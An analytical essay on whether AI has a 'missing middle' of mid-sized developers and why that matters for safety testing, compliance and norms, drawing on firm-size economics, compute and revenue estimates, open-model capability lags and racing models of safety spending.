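# What a shortage of mid-sized AI developers means for safety

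## What counts as a middle tier, and what it could do for safety

A few giant labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have far more computing power than any other developer of general-purpose AI models. There are also very many small open-weight projects, often run by a few unpaid people who adapt a model that someone else has published. The middle tier is made up of developers between these two groups, with a few hundred staff each. The worry is that this tier has few developers, or is losing them, and that AI safety depends on it more than people have noticed.

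Before releasing a model, a giant lab would normally test how good it is at finding security holes in software. The lab would also have a safety framework, which is a published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three volunteers who retrain a downloaded model over a few weekends have neither the tests nor the framework, and they may not know what their version can now do. A firm of three hundred people could probably do a decent part of this. Very little research directly addresses whether such firms do, or whether it matters how many of them there are.

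Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts its training data well. Developers usually follow this with post-training, in which they reward the model for useful answers or finished tasks. The usual measure of scale is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only those active parameters count.

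A model's parameters are also called its weights. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run the model and change it without permission, and it cannot take them back. Developers that keep the weights on their own servers and sell access can watch how people use the model and cut them off.

Evaluation means finding out whether a model is dangerous. It takes specialist staff, computing power, test material and access to the model, which together make up a developer's evaluation capacity. In third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer does this work, such as a government institute or a non-profit. Much of the cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the size of the firm. For example, a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons costs about as much to build for a developer with fifty customers as for one with fifty million.

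### Where the boundary falls

The middle tier consists of developers that train their own general-purpose models with paid staff, typically in the hundreds, but with a small fraction of the largest labs' computing power. It excludes volunteer projects and companies that build products on somebody else's model. Whether a developer releases open weights doesn't matter, because developers of every size do. The definition is flexible about headcount but strict about computing power, which is unfortunate because computing power is what developers disclose least.

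Mistral, a French company launched in 2023, is the easiest company to place in the middle tier, but even its case is not clear-cut. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the announcement of its September 2026 funding round, reports a €3 billion raise and a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral will spend some of the money on computing power for training. However, the announcement gives no figures for staff or chips, and a valuation reflects what investors expect, which is a poor guide to what a firm can test today. Mistral belongs in the tier for now, but it might not after a few more rounds like this one.

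Cohere, a Canadian company, sells models to businesses and governments. In September 2026 it announced an agreement to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval, which would take its staff past 1,000. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a headline figure of $20 billion for the deal. A Chinese financial news report, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (中财网, 2026), puts Cohere's recurring revenue at about $240 million a year. A thousand people is strictly more than "hundreds", but Cohere still counts as mid-sized here because a company that installs software for corporate clients needs many people who never train a model.

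The size of Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, depends heavily on the measure used. It took in 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026 and spent more than twice that on research and development, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Doubling the half-year revenue gives less than $300 million a year. The headline of Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) gives annualised revenue of $1.6 billion for August, more than five times as much, because sales were growing so fast. By stock market value, it looks larger still. Shares that Z.ai first sold in January had risen more than tenfold by September. In July it sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), according to 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*.

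Computing power is a somewhat steadier measure. One of Z.ai's recent models, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 18 billion active parameters and a training set on the order of 30 trillion tokens, according to 李. If each token went through once, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. But Flash is the firm's cheap model, and the estimate leaves out post-training, which matters more than it used to. Z.ai reports that extra post-training lets GLM-5.3 complete over 50% more coding tasks than GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. Z.ai also runs its models for customers on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which no small project could obtain. Z.ai is probably at the top edge of the tier.

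Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has no such revenue and no shares to sell. But it pays its researchers and trains its own models, so it counts as part of the middle tier. Excluding it would assume that only companies can do what a middle tier is supposed to do.

Amazon and Nvidia are hard to classify for a different reason. Both train general-purpose models, and neither ranks among the leading labs, so they look mid-sized if judged by their models. But they are among the largest companies in the world and could spend far more on testers or lawyers than a mid-sized developer could. This matters because the argument for a middle tier is largely about what independent firms of modest means can afford. Including Amazon and Nvidia makes the tier look healthier, so anyone counting should give figures both with and without them.

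### What "missing" can mean

The phrase "missing middle" comes from development economics, where it refers to a shortage of mid-sized firms in poor countries. One theory is that small firms cannot borrow enough to grow. Another is that small firms escape taxes and rules, large firms earn enough to bear them, and firms in between are big enough for inspectors to notice but too small to make the burden worthwhile. The second theory resembles the worry about AI developers, with an AI regulator in place of the inspectors.

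Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, checked whether the shortage existed. They plotted manufacturing firms in India, Indonesia and Mexico by number of workers, using data that included informal firms, the small businesses that most surveys leave out. If the middle were missing in the strict sense, the plot would have two peaks with a dip between them. They found one peak, at the very smallest sizes, and a smooth decline after it. Mid-sized and large firms were both scarcer than in the United States. Amodio and Poschke's slides, *Firm Size Distribution* (2026), show that large firms account for more than 80% of employment in high-income countries and less than 25% in low-income ones.

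Hsieh and Olken traced the belief in a gap to a widely cited table by the economist James Tybout, which for most countries sorted workers into three bins by the size of their employer: 1–9 workers, 10–49, and 50 or more. They could reproduce the gap by sorting their own data the same way. In Indonesia in 2006, 54% of manufacturing workers were in the smallest firms, 12% in the middle bin and 34% in the largest. The gap depends on both counting workers, which gives larger firms more weight, and using wide bins. It disappears when firms are counted instead (97%, 3% and 0.4%) or when workers are plotted in narrow bins.

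Invented figures for an imaginary AI industry make this easier to see.

| Staff per developer | Number of developers | Combined staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10–99 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 100–299 | 20 | 3,600 |
| 300–599 | 8 | 3,400 |
| 600–999 | 4 | 3,200 |
| 1,000–1,999 | 2 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 or more | 1 | 2,800 |

Both columns of figures fall at every step, so this industry has no gap. If we sort its developers into three bins, with cuts at 10 and 300 staff, small developers employ 10,000 people, mid-sized ones 7,600 and large ones 12,400, so the middle appears to be missing. With cuts at 100 and 1,000, the totals are 14,000, 10,200 and 5,800, and the gap disappears. The top bin has no upper limit, so a low cut puts the whole long tail of larger developers in it. The same false gap could easily appear when anyone divides real AI developers into giant, mid-sized and small and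 compares their shares of staff or computing power.

Tybout (2014) replied in *The Missing Middle, Revisited* that two peaks are the wrong thing to look for. The policies that squeeze mid-sized firms change over time, officials enforce them unevenly, and many have no fixed link to headcount, so we shouldn't expect a clean break in the distribution. The better test is whether mid-sized firms have a smaller share than they would in an undistorted economy.

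Nobody can observe that economy, so Tybout approximated it with a Pareto curve, which fits firm sizes reasonably well in other research. Under this curve, the proportion of firms with more than *x* workers is *x*^(−*k*), so a larger *k* means a larger proportion of small firms. Firms with between *a* and *b* workers then employ a share *a*^(1−*k*) − *b*^(1−*k*) of the workforce. Tybout picked the *k* that best fitted each country, which allows for firms being generally smaller in poor countries, and compared the prediction with the data. In India in 2011, firms with 10–49 workers employed 12% of the workforce, 8.4 percentage points less than the curve predicts. The shortfall was 8.5 points in Indonesia and 3 in Mexico, while the United States had a surplus of 13.4.

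This result also depends on the bins, though less. When Tybout moved the middle to 50–200 workers, using other data, India's shortfall shrank to 2.9 points, and China, then still a poor country, had a surplus of 15.4. Tybout drew no strong conclusions about causes, but Hsieh and Olken have some evidence against a simple regulatory explanation. Indian firms with more than 100 workers need permission for layoffs, so one would expect firms to cluster just below that size. But there were 1,370 firms with 97–100 workers and 1,013 with 101–104, a difference of a few hundred in a country with 17 million manufacturing firms.

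The two sides disagree more about which question to ask than about the data. Tsaedu, Chen and Azmete (2023), in *Firm Size Distribution in African Manufacturing Firms*, asked both questions of the same Ethiopian records. They found no second peak, but they did find a gap in employment shares by Tybout's test. Abreha, Cirera and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Missing Middle*, studied Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Ghana and Rwanda and found a gap in employment shares only when they included informal firms. Among registered firms alone, the distribution had much the same shape as in the United States.

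Small open-weight projects resemble informal firms. Most have no payroll and many have no legal existence, so whether the AI industry lacks a middle tier may depend on whether hobbyists who adapt models count as developers. For safety purposes they probably should, because people can download and misuse their models either way.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Poor countries have few large firms, whereas nobody thinks AI is short of them. Tybout's test also needs a benchmark, and AI has no good one. Training is so expensive that even an undistorted AI industry might have only a few large developers, and a curve fitted to a few dozen firms would not prove much. It may be better to ask the cruder question of whether there are enough mid-sized developers to do the jobs people hope they would do.

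### Absorbed, broken up or never formed

A shortage of mid-sized developers can arise in several ways, with different consequences for safety. A giant may absorb a mid-sized developer. Microsoft came close to this in March 2024, when it hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI without buying the company. In such a case, the researchers keep their salaries, gain computing power, and come under the giant's safety framework, which may well be stricter than their old one. But the field loses an independent employer and a second opinion.

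A mid-sized developer may instead break up, with its people scattering into small projects. Their skills survive, but no organisation is left with the budget, or perhaps the legal duty, to test the models the firm had already released. Or a mid-sized developer may never form, because a team of ten cannot raise the money for a large training run and either stays at ten or takes jobs at a giant lab. This outcome is the hardest to detect, since no merger or closure appears in the records. The remedies also differ, because blocking mergers does nothing for firms that never form, and cheap computing power for start-ups does little to stop a giant from hiring their staff.

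In the African data, Abreha and colleagues found no missing middle among new firms. The gap appeared among older firms, as surviving registered firms grew and informal ones stayed small. They had data from only one point in time for each country, so they could not separate the effect of firms growing from that of weaker firms closing. Still, their finding is a reason not to treat a thin middle as proof that mid-sized firms cannot get started.

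Some real cases fit none of these patterns. Cohere and Aleph Alpha, for example, are two mid-sized firms joining each other. According to 中财网, Aleph Alpha had already moved from building frontier models to integration software, so it had left the middle tier while staying in business. A firm can also leave the tier by becoming a giant.

### Four things a middle tier might do

The case for caring about any of this rests on four hypotheses:

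- **Testing:** mid-sized developers add evaluation capacity outside the giant labs, because they can afford specialist testers and know from their own work how models fail.
- **Employing safety researchers:** they give researchers who leave a giant lab, or never wanted to join one, somewhere else to do paid work on serious models.
- **Complying with law:** they can meet duties to document, test and report that would overwhelm a project of three people, so regulators can extend those duties beyond the giants.
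- **Passing on norms:** they help with norm diffusion, the spread of a safety practice to organisations that nobody forced to adopt it, by taking up the giants' practices in a form that smaller projects can copy.

Each of these hypotheses could be false. A mid-sized firm racing to keep up might spend all its spare money on chips, and small projects might copy the largest developers directly. The hypotheses also depend on different measures of size. Jobs for safety researchers depend partly on total headcount, which the Cohere merger need not change, and partly on the number of separate employers, which it cuts by one. For norms, the number of firms probably matters more than their size. Testing depends on how much specialist staff and computing power there is, regardless of which organisations have it.

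## Counts of AI developers by size

Nobody has taken a census of AI developers by size, so the evidence comes from partial counts made for other purposes. The developers below the giant labs have far less computing power and revenue, and few of them are mid-sized by either measure. But the best mid-sized developers are only about three to seven months behind the giant labs in what their models can do.

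We could learn the most about jobs and testing from staff numbers, but they are the least complete data. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, includes staff counts for many major developers. Because it focuses on major developers, it is a poor guide to how many smaller ones exist.

The broadest count also does little to show how many mid-sized developers there are. A Chinese government research academy counted 37,664 AI companies worldwide, according to *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026). Among them were 286 "unicorns", or start-ups worth more than $1 billion, including 55 in large language models. A company can build a large business on language models without training one, so these 55 may not all train their own models, though they would make a healthy middle tier if they did.

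### Computing power

The best estimates of computing power cover only the industry's largest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures below for December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and faster chips count as more than one.

| Developer | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
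| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from indirect evidence, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for OpenAI's own investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent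 company's hardware goes to the lab and how much to advertising or cloud customers.

All five are giant labs. Epoch AI (2026) began with the US industry, which its researchers know best, and has no estimates yet for Mistral, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Z.ai's cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips gives a rough idea of how far computing power drops below fifth place. Even if each chip matched an H100, which is probably generous, the cluster would have about a sixth of SpaceXAI's computing power and a seventeenth of OpenAI's. Z.ai may rent more elsewhere, but it is at the top of the middle tier, so most mid-sized developers presumably have less.

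The gap is probably growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The €3 billion that Mistral raised in September would cover about a month of spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the five labs together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers and to running open-weight models, but a lot of it goes to uses such as advertising and video recommendations, and Epoch did not attempt a breakdown. In Epoch's deliberately simple projection, the two leaders start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.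 Epoch thinks these two labs are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips in 2026. That rise may already be affecting mid-sized developers, which often rent from the same cloud companies.

Another measure is how many developers have trained a model with at least a given amount of computing power. Epoch AI lists models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models from 12 developers. The five labs in the table made 23 of them. Four came from Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia, which are very large companies. Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection made two each, but Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft, which leaves Mistral and Z.ai as the only active mid-sized developers on the list.

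I wouldn't put much weight on exactly two.

Four of the six mid-sized models are within 20% of the threshold. Epoch calculated a figure below the threshold for Inflection-2.5, but raised the estimate because the model outperformed its predecessor. Epoch's estimates of computing power from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists 22 more models that might belong above the threshold. The list is also more than a year old.

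### Revenue and investment

The drop is even steeper in revenue. The figures below are annualised (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) and come from an Epoch report of October 2026, as described by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Developer | Country | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion |
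| ByteDance | China | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | China | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | China | $0.8 billion |

OpenAI's AI revenue is ten times ByteDance's, while below ByteDance no firm earns even twice as much as the next. Part of the gap exists because the table leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell AI inside other products, making their AI revenue hard to separate. Some of them might well fall between $4 billion and $40 billion, but they are also very large companies, so adding them would fill the gap in the table without adding any mid-sized firms. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba are also too low, since they mostly cover sales of access to models.

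Other estimates differ in the details. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million and the total for seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion, still about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* describes an analysis by The Information in which those two companies take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. Many of the other 32 sell applications, so the 89% share is weaker evidence about model developers than it seems.

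The gap in revenue between firms understates the gap in what they can spend on safety. Rhodium estimates gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at 65% for Anthropic, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic has about $42 billion a year left for research, training and everything else, and MiniMax about $140 million. Anthropic's revenue is 80 times MiniMax's, but it has 300 times as much left for these costs.

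Open weights are one reason for the thin margins, because anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on August 26, 2026, and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. 张 reports that 12 competitors were offering it a day later and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at a lower price. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models, although it earns good margins on that part.

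Investors have so far covered the difference. In the United States, they favour the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture capital committed to start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. That total covers start-ups of every kind, so the share doesn't show that mid-sized AI developers were short of money. In China, mid-sized developers plainly weren't. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, 凤凰网 reports. The 2026 figure includes stock market listings and the 2025 figure only private investment, but that difference doesn't explain a twentyfold increase.

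It is less clear whether the money will keep coming. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* argues that continued expansion probably depends on the stock market, and that state investors will keep preferring chips to AI labs. Valuations are already high. Rhodium estimates that investors value OpenAI at 34 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, compared with 46 for Z.ai, 50 for Moonshot and 163 for DeepSeek. A general fall in AI valuations could therefore hurt mid-sized developers more than the largest ones.

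### The small end

Download records are the best evidence on small open-weight projects. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the complete download records of Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open weights, from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts each user at most once a day per model. Many of its comparisons exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

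Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. The share from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%, and the share from volunteer communities rose from almost nothing to about 10%. Google, Meta and OpenAI together once had 40–60% of downloads, but their share became marginal.

Much of the shift towards the smallest developers came from image models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of hobbyists published versions that imitate particular artistic styles. Models that generate text made up only a fifth of downloads in 2025. The median downloaded model is also tiny, with 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023. The average rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period because a minority of users downloaded very large models. Most of the small developers' projects are probably too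 weak to need testing for dangerous capabilities. The ones that matter for safety adapt the few very large models, and download shares don't show how many of these adaptations there are.

Downloads had also begun to concentrate again by 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of downloads of models from the most recent year. Another 22% or more went to three groups that repackage other developers' models, mostly by storing the parameters less precisely so that the models run on cheaper machines. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6%. Repackagers distribute large developers' models to ordinary users, but they don't belong to the middle tier because they don't train models themselves. Still, warnings or test results attached to open models by a handful of repackagers would reach many people.

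The study can't show whether mid-sized developers are scarce, because it sorts organisations by type, so a start-up of two hundred people and Google both count as companies. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use.

### Departures and arrivals

Nobody seems to keep a regular count of developers that stop training their own models, so any tally includes only the cases that made the news. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all gave up or cut back their work on large models after losing their leaders to giant companies in 2024. Aleph Alpha is a possible fourth because it has moved away from frontier models, although Deutscher describes it as still developing small language models. Losing three or four firms would matter much more to a tier of a dozen than to a tier of fifty. The best-known mid-sized developers today are Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Ai2, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek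 and two younger American firms, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines. Since that list has only ten names, the total is probably closer to a dozen or two than to fifty.

The Cohere merger would reduce the count to nine. The companies first announced the deal in April 2026. They call it a merger, but a source told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere, the larger firm, is buying Aleph Alpha (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha had raised about $126 million in total, little more than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day. The combined firm should be much better funded, since the German retail group Schwarz has pledged €500 million and Cohere is reportedly close to raising $2–3 billion. So the merger may well leave more money for testers, even with one fewer developer.

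Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Ai2's open OLMo models, gives a more general reason to expect departures. His Interconnects essay *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* starts from the rising cost of training a competitive model, which is moving from millions of dollars to billions. A developer that gives away its best model gives up revenue that could pay for the next one. Lambert therefore expects more companies to release small, specialised models and fewer to release open models near the frontier. On this view, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all look precarious. Nvidia can afford to fund open models, but it might stop if they began to compete with its biggest customers or if its chip profits shrank.

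More businesses will come to depend on open models. Lambert concludes that they will eventually form a consortium to fund a model together, with each member paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of a frontier model. Lambert admits that the natural reaction is to expect it to fail, because training a model takes focus and a committee would have to please everybody.

Evidence since then has been mixed. Chinese developers have received large amounts of money, which makes imminent financial trouble seem unlikely, although Lambert was writing about the coming years. Their licences fit the argument better. *Open Language Models*, a set of lecture slides (Lambert, 2026), lists licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M3 that require businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly asking the big cloud companies for up to 30% of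 what they earn from Kimi K3. If enough of them pay, an open developer might be able to fund itself. Otherwise, it may stop releasing its weights, which would hurt people who use open models, but it would still have its staff and could still test the models it trains.

Entries into the middle tier are harder to judge than exits. Lambert expected Reflection AI to challenge some of the Chinese developers with a large open model, and Thinking Machines to be among the companies releasing smaller models for others to adapt. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western firms released open models in the week before October 7, 2026. But new models often come from old and very large companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for delivering food, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips. This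 is an impressive entry into AI development, but Meituan is too large to count as a mid-sized developer.

### What the models can do

Mid-sized developers' models don't seem to be falling further behind, as they should be if those developers were becoming less competitive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model was by then at 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

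Lags at release show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can finish. These measures compare released models, and giant labs often have better unreleased ones, so the true lag is somewhat longer.

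The lag also seems longer for hacking, one of the abilities that safety testers worry about most. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two findings are compatible because those months included April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

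Because mid-sized developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have succeeded in staying close behind the giant labs, they may need to run roughly the tests those labs needed half a year earlier, with a small fraction of the money.

The lag has two weaknesses as evidence about the middle tier. First, open-weight developers come in every size, and the American runner-up in Raschka's comparison, 177 days behind, is Amazon. Second, the lag tracks only the best open model at any time, so one excellent firm could keep it short even if every other mid-sized developer gave up. Rankings offer some reassurance. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open, though those four open models may not represent four mid-sized developers.

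### Differences between countries

The gap is most obvious in the United States. All five of the labs with the most computing power are there, and American investors put most of their venture money into two of them. Amazon leads the country's mid-sized developers even in open-weight models.

In China, by contrast, developers' revenues fall in small steps from ByteDance to MiniMax, and Z.ai earns nearly half as much from AI as ByteDance does. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted in August that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. But China seems to have many mid-sized developers partly because its largest ones are smaller than America's. Rhodium estimates China's spending on AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. ByteDance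 and Alibaba can also draw on their shopping and advertising businesses, while Z.ai has no such businesses. State support has helped too, but Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it is not guaranteed to last.

Europe and Canada have no giant labs, so their leading developers are mid-sized. Soltys calls Cohere and Mistral the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China. Both attract customers that want a supplier outside American and Chinese jurisdiction. Those customers may accept a model that is some months behind, which gives the two firms some protection from larger competitors while that preference lasts.

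## Economic models of firm size and safety spending

A mid-sized developer may need nearly the same tests as a giant lab, but it will only run them if it has a reason to pay for them. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of how firms trade safety against profit or speed. These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but not what Mistral or Z.ai actually does. Their conclusions differ on whether extra competitors make AI safer.

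### A testing programme with a fixed cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme to test for dangerous capabilities costs *F* = $20 million, whatever the size of the firm, and cuts the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. If the firm would lose *V* in such an incident, the programme is worth 0.02 × *V* to it. A firm that cares only about its own money will pay for the programme if 0.02 × *V* > *F*, so *V* must be more than $1 billion.

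| Developer | What it would lose (*V*) | Value of testing to it | Tests if *F* = $20 million? | Tests if *F* = $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant lab | $100 billion | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized developer | $2 billion | $40 million | Yes | No |
| Small project | $10 million | $200,000 | No | No |

If the testing programme costs $50 million, the threshold rises to $2.5 billion and the mid-sized developer stops testing. The giant lab would keep testing until the programme cost $2 billion, and the small project wouldn't test if it cost more than $200,000. So if testing gets more expensive, as it probably does when models become more capable, mid-sized developers are the first to drop out.

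Small projects could share a programme. If it worked equally well for all their models, a hundred projects would together gain 100 × $200,000 = $20 million, which is exactly what the programme costs. That is plausible if all hundred adapt the same downloaded model, but much less so if they don't. Every project would also have to join, because if one refused, the other 99 would be $200,000 short. Each project would rather the others paid, so a shared safety service (a body that tests for many organisations too small to do it themselves) would probably need outside money.

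So far the firms have counted only their own losses. Suppose the incident would also do $5 billion of damage to other people. Testing is then worth another $100 million to society, and all three developers should test even if it costs $50 million. The usual remedy is to make firms pay for the damage they cause, but a firm can't lose more than it is worth. If the $10 million the small project stands to lose is everything it has, the prospect of a $5 billion court award won't change its decision. The mid-sized developer has more to lose, but still less than the damage it could cause.

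By this arithmetic, some real mid-sized developers should test without hesitation. Investors value Mistral at more than €21 billion, far above either threshold. But a firm with a high valuation can still lack the cash to fund testing without delaying its next model. A $20 million programme would take about 14% of what MiniMax has left each year after direct costs, compared with about 0.05% for Anthropic.

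The example also assumes the same 2-point reduction in risk for every developer. Most small projects work with models too weak to cause a serious incident, so not testing may be the right decision for them. The $20 million price is made up and is not an estimate of what firms spend to comply with safety laws.

### A race between teams

The example above has no rivals, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

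A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary over a range of width µ, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is half the capability range if µ = 2 but a tenth of it if µ = 10.

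If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. Safety falls as *n* grows because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and its own recklessness hurts it only if it wins.

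Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Putting *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 2 | Own capability | 33% | 67% |
| µ = 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
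| µ = 10 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 10 | Own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| µ = 10 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would normally help. They also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

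*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more favourable result about a different kind of information. Two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and further progress brings a growing risk of a disaster that ruins both. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will notice and follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. So it may be helpful for labs to know whether their rivals have paused, even though it may be harmful for them to know how strong their rivals are. But when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, learning slightly faster can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

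Armstrong and colleagues' model describes a final race to build one decisive system better than it describes today's market, where dozens of releases have not ended the race. In the model, safety slows teams down but requires no spending, so there are no fixed costs. The model also gives all teams the same range of possible capability, so it cannot represent a lab with 17 times the computing power of another.

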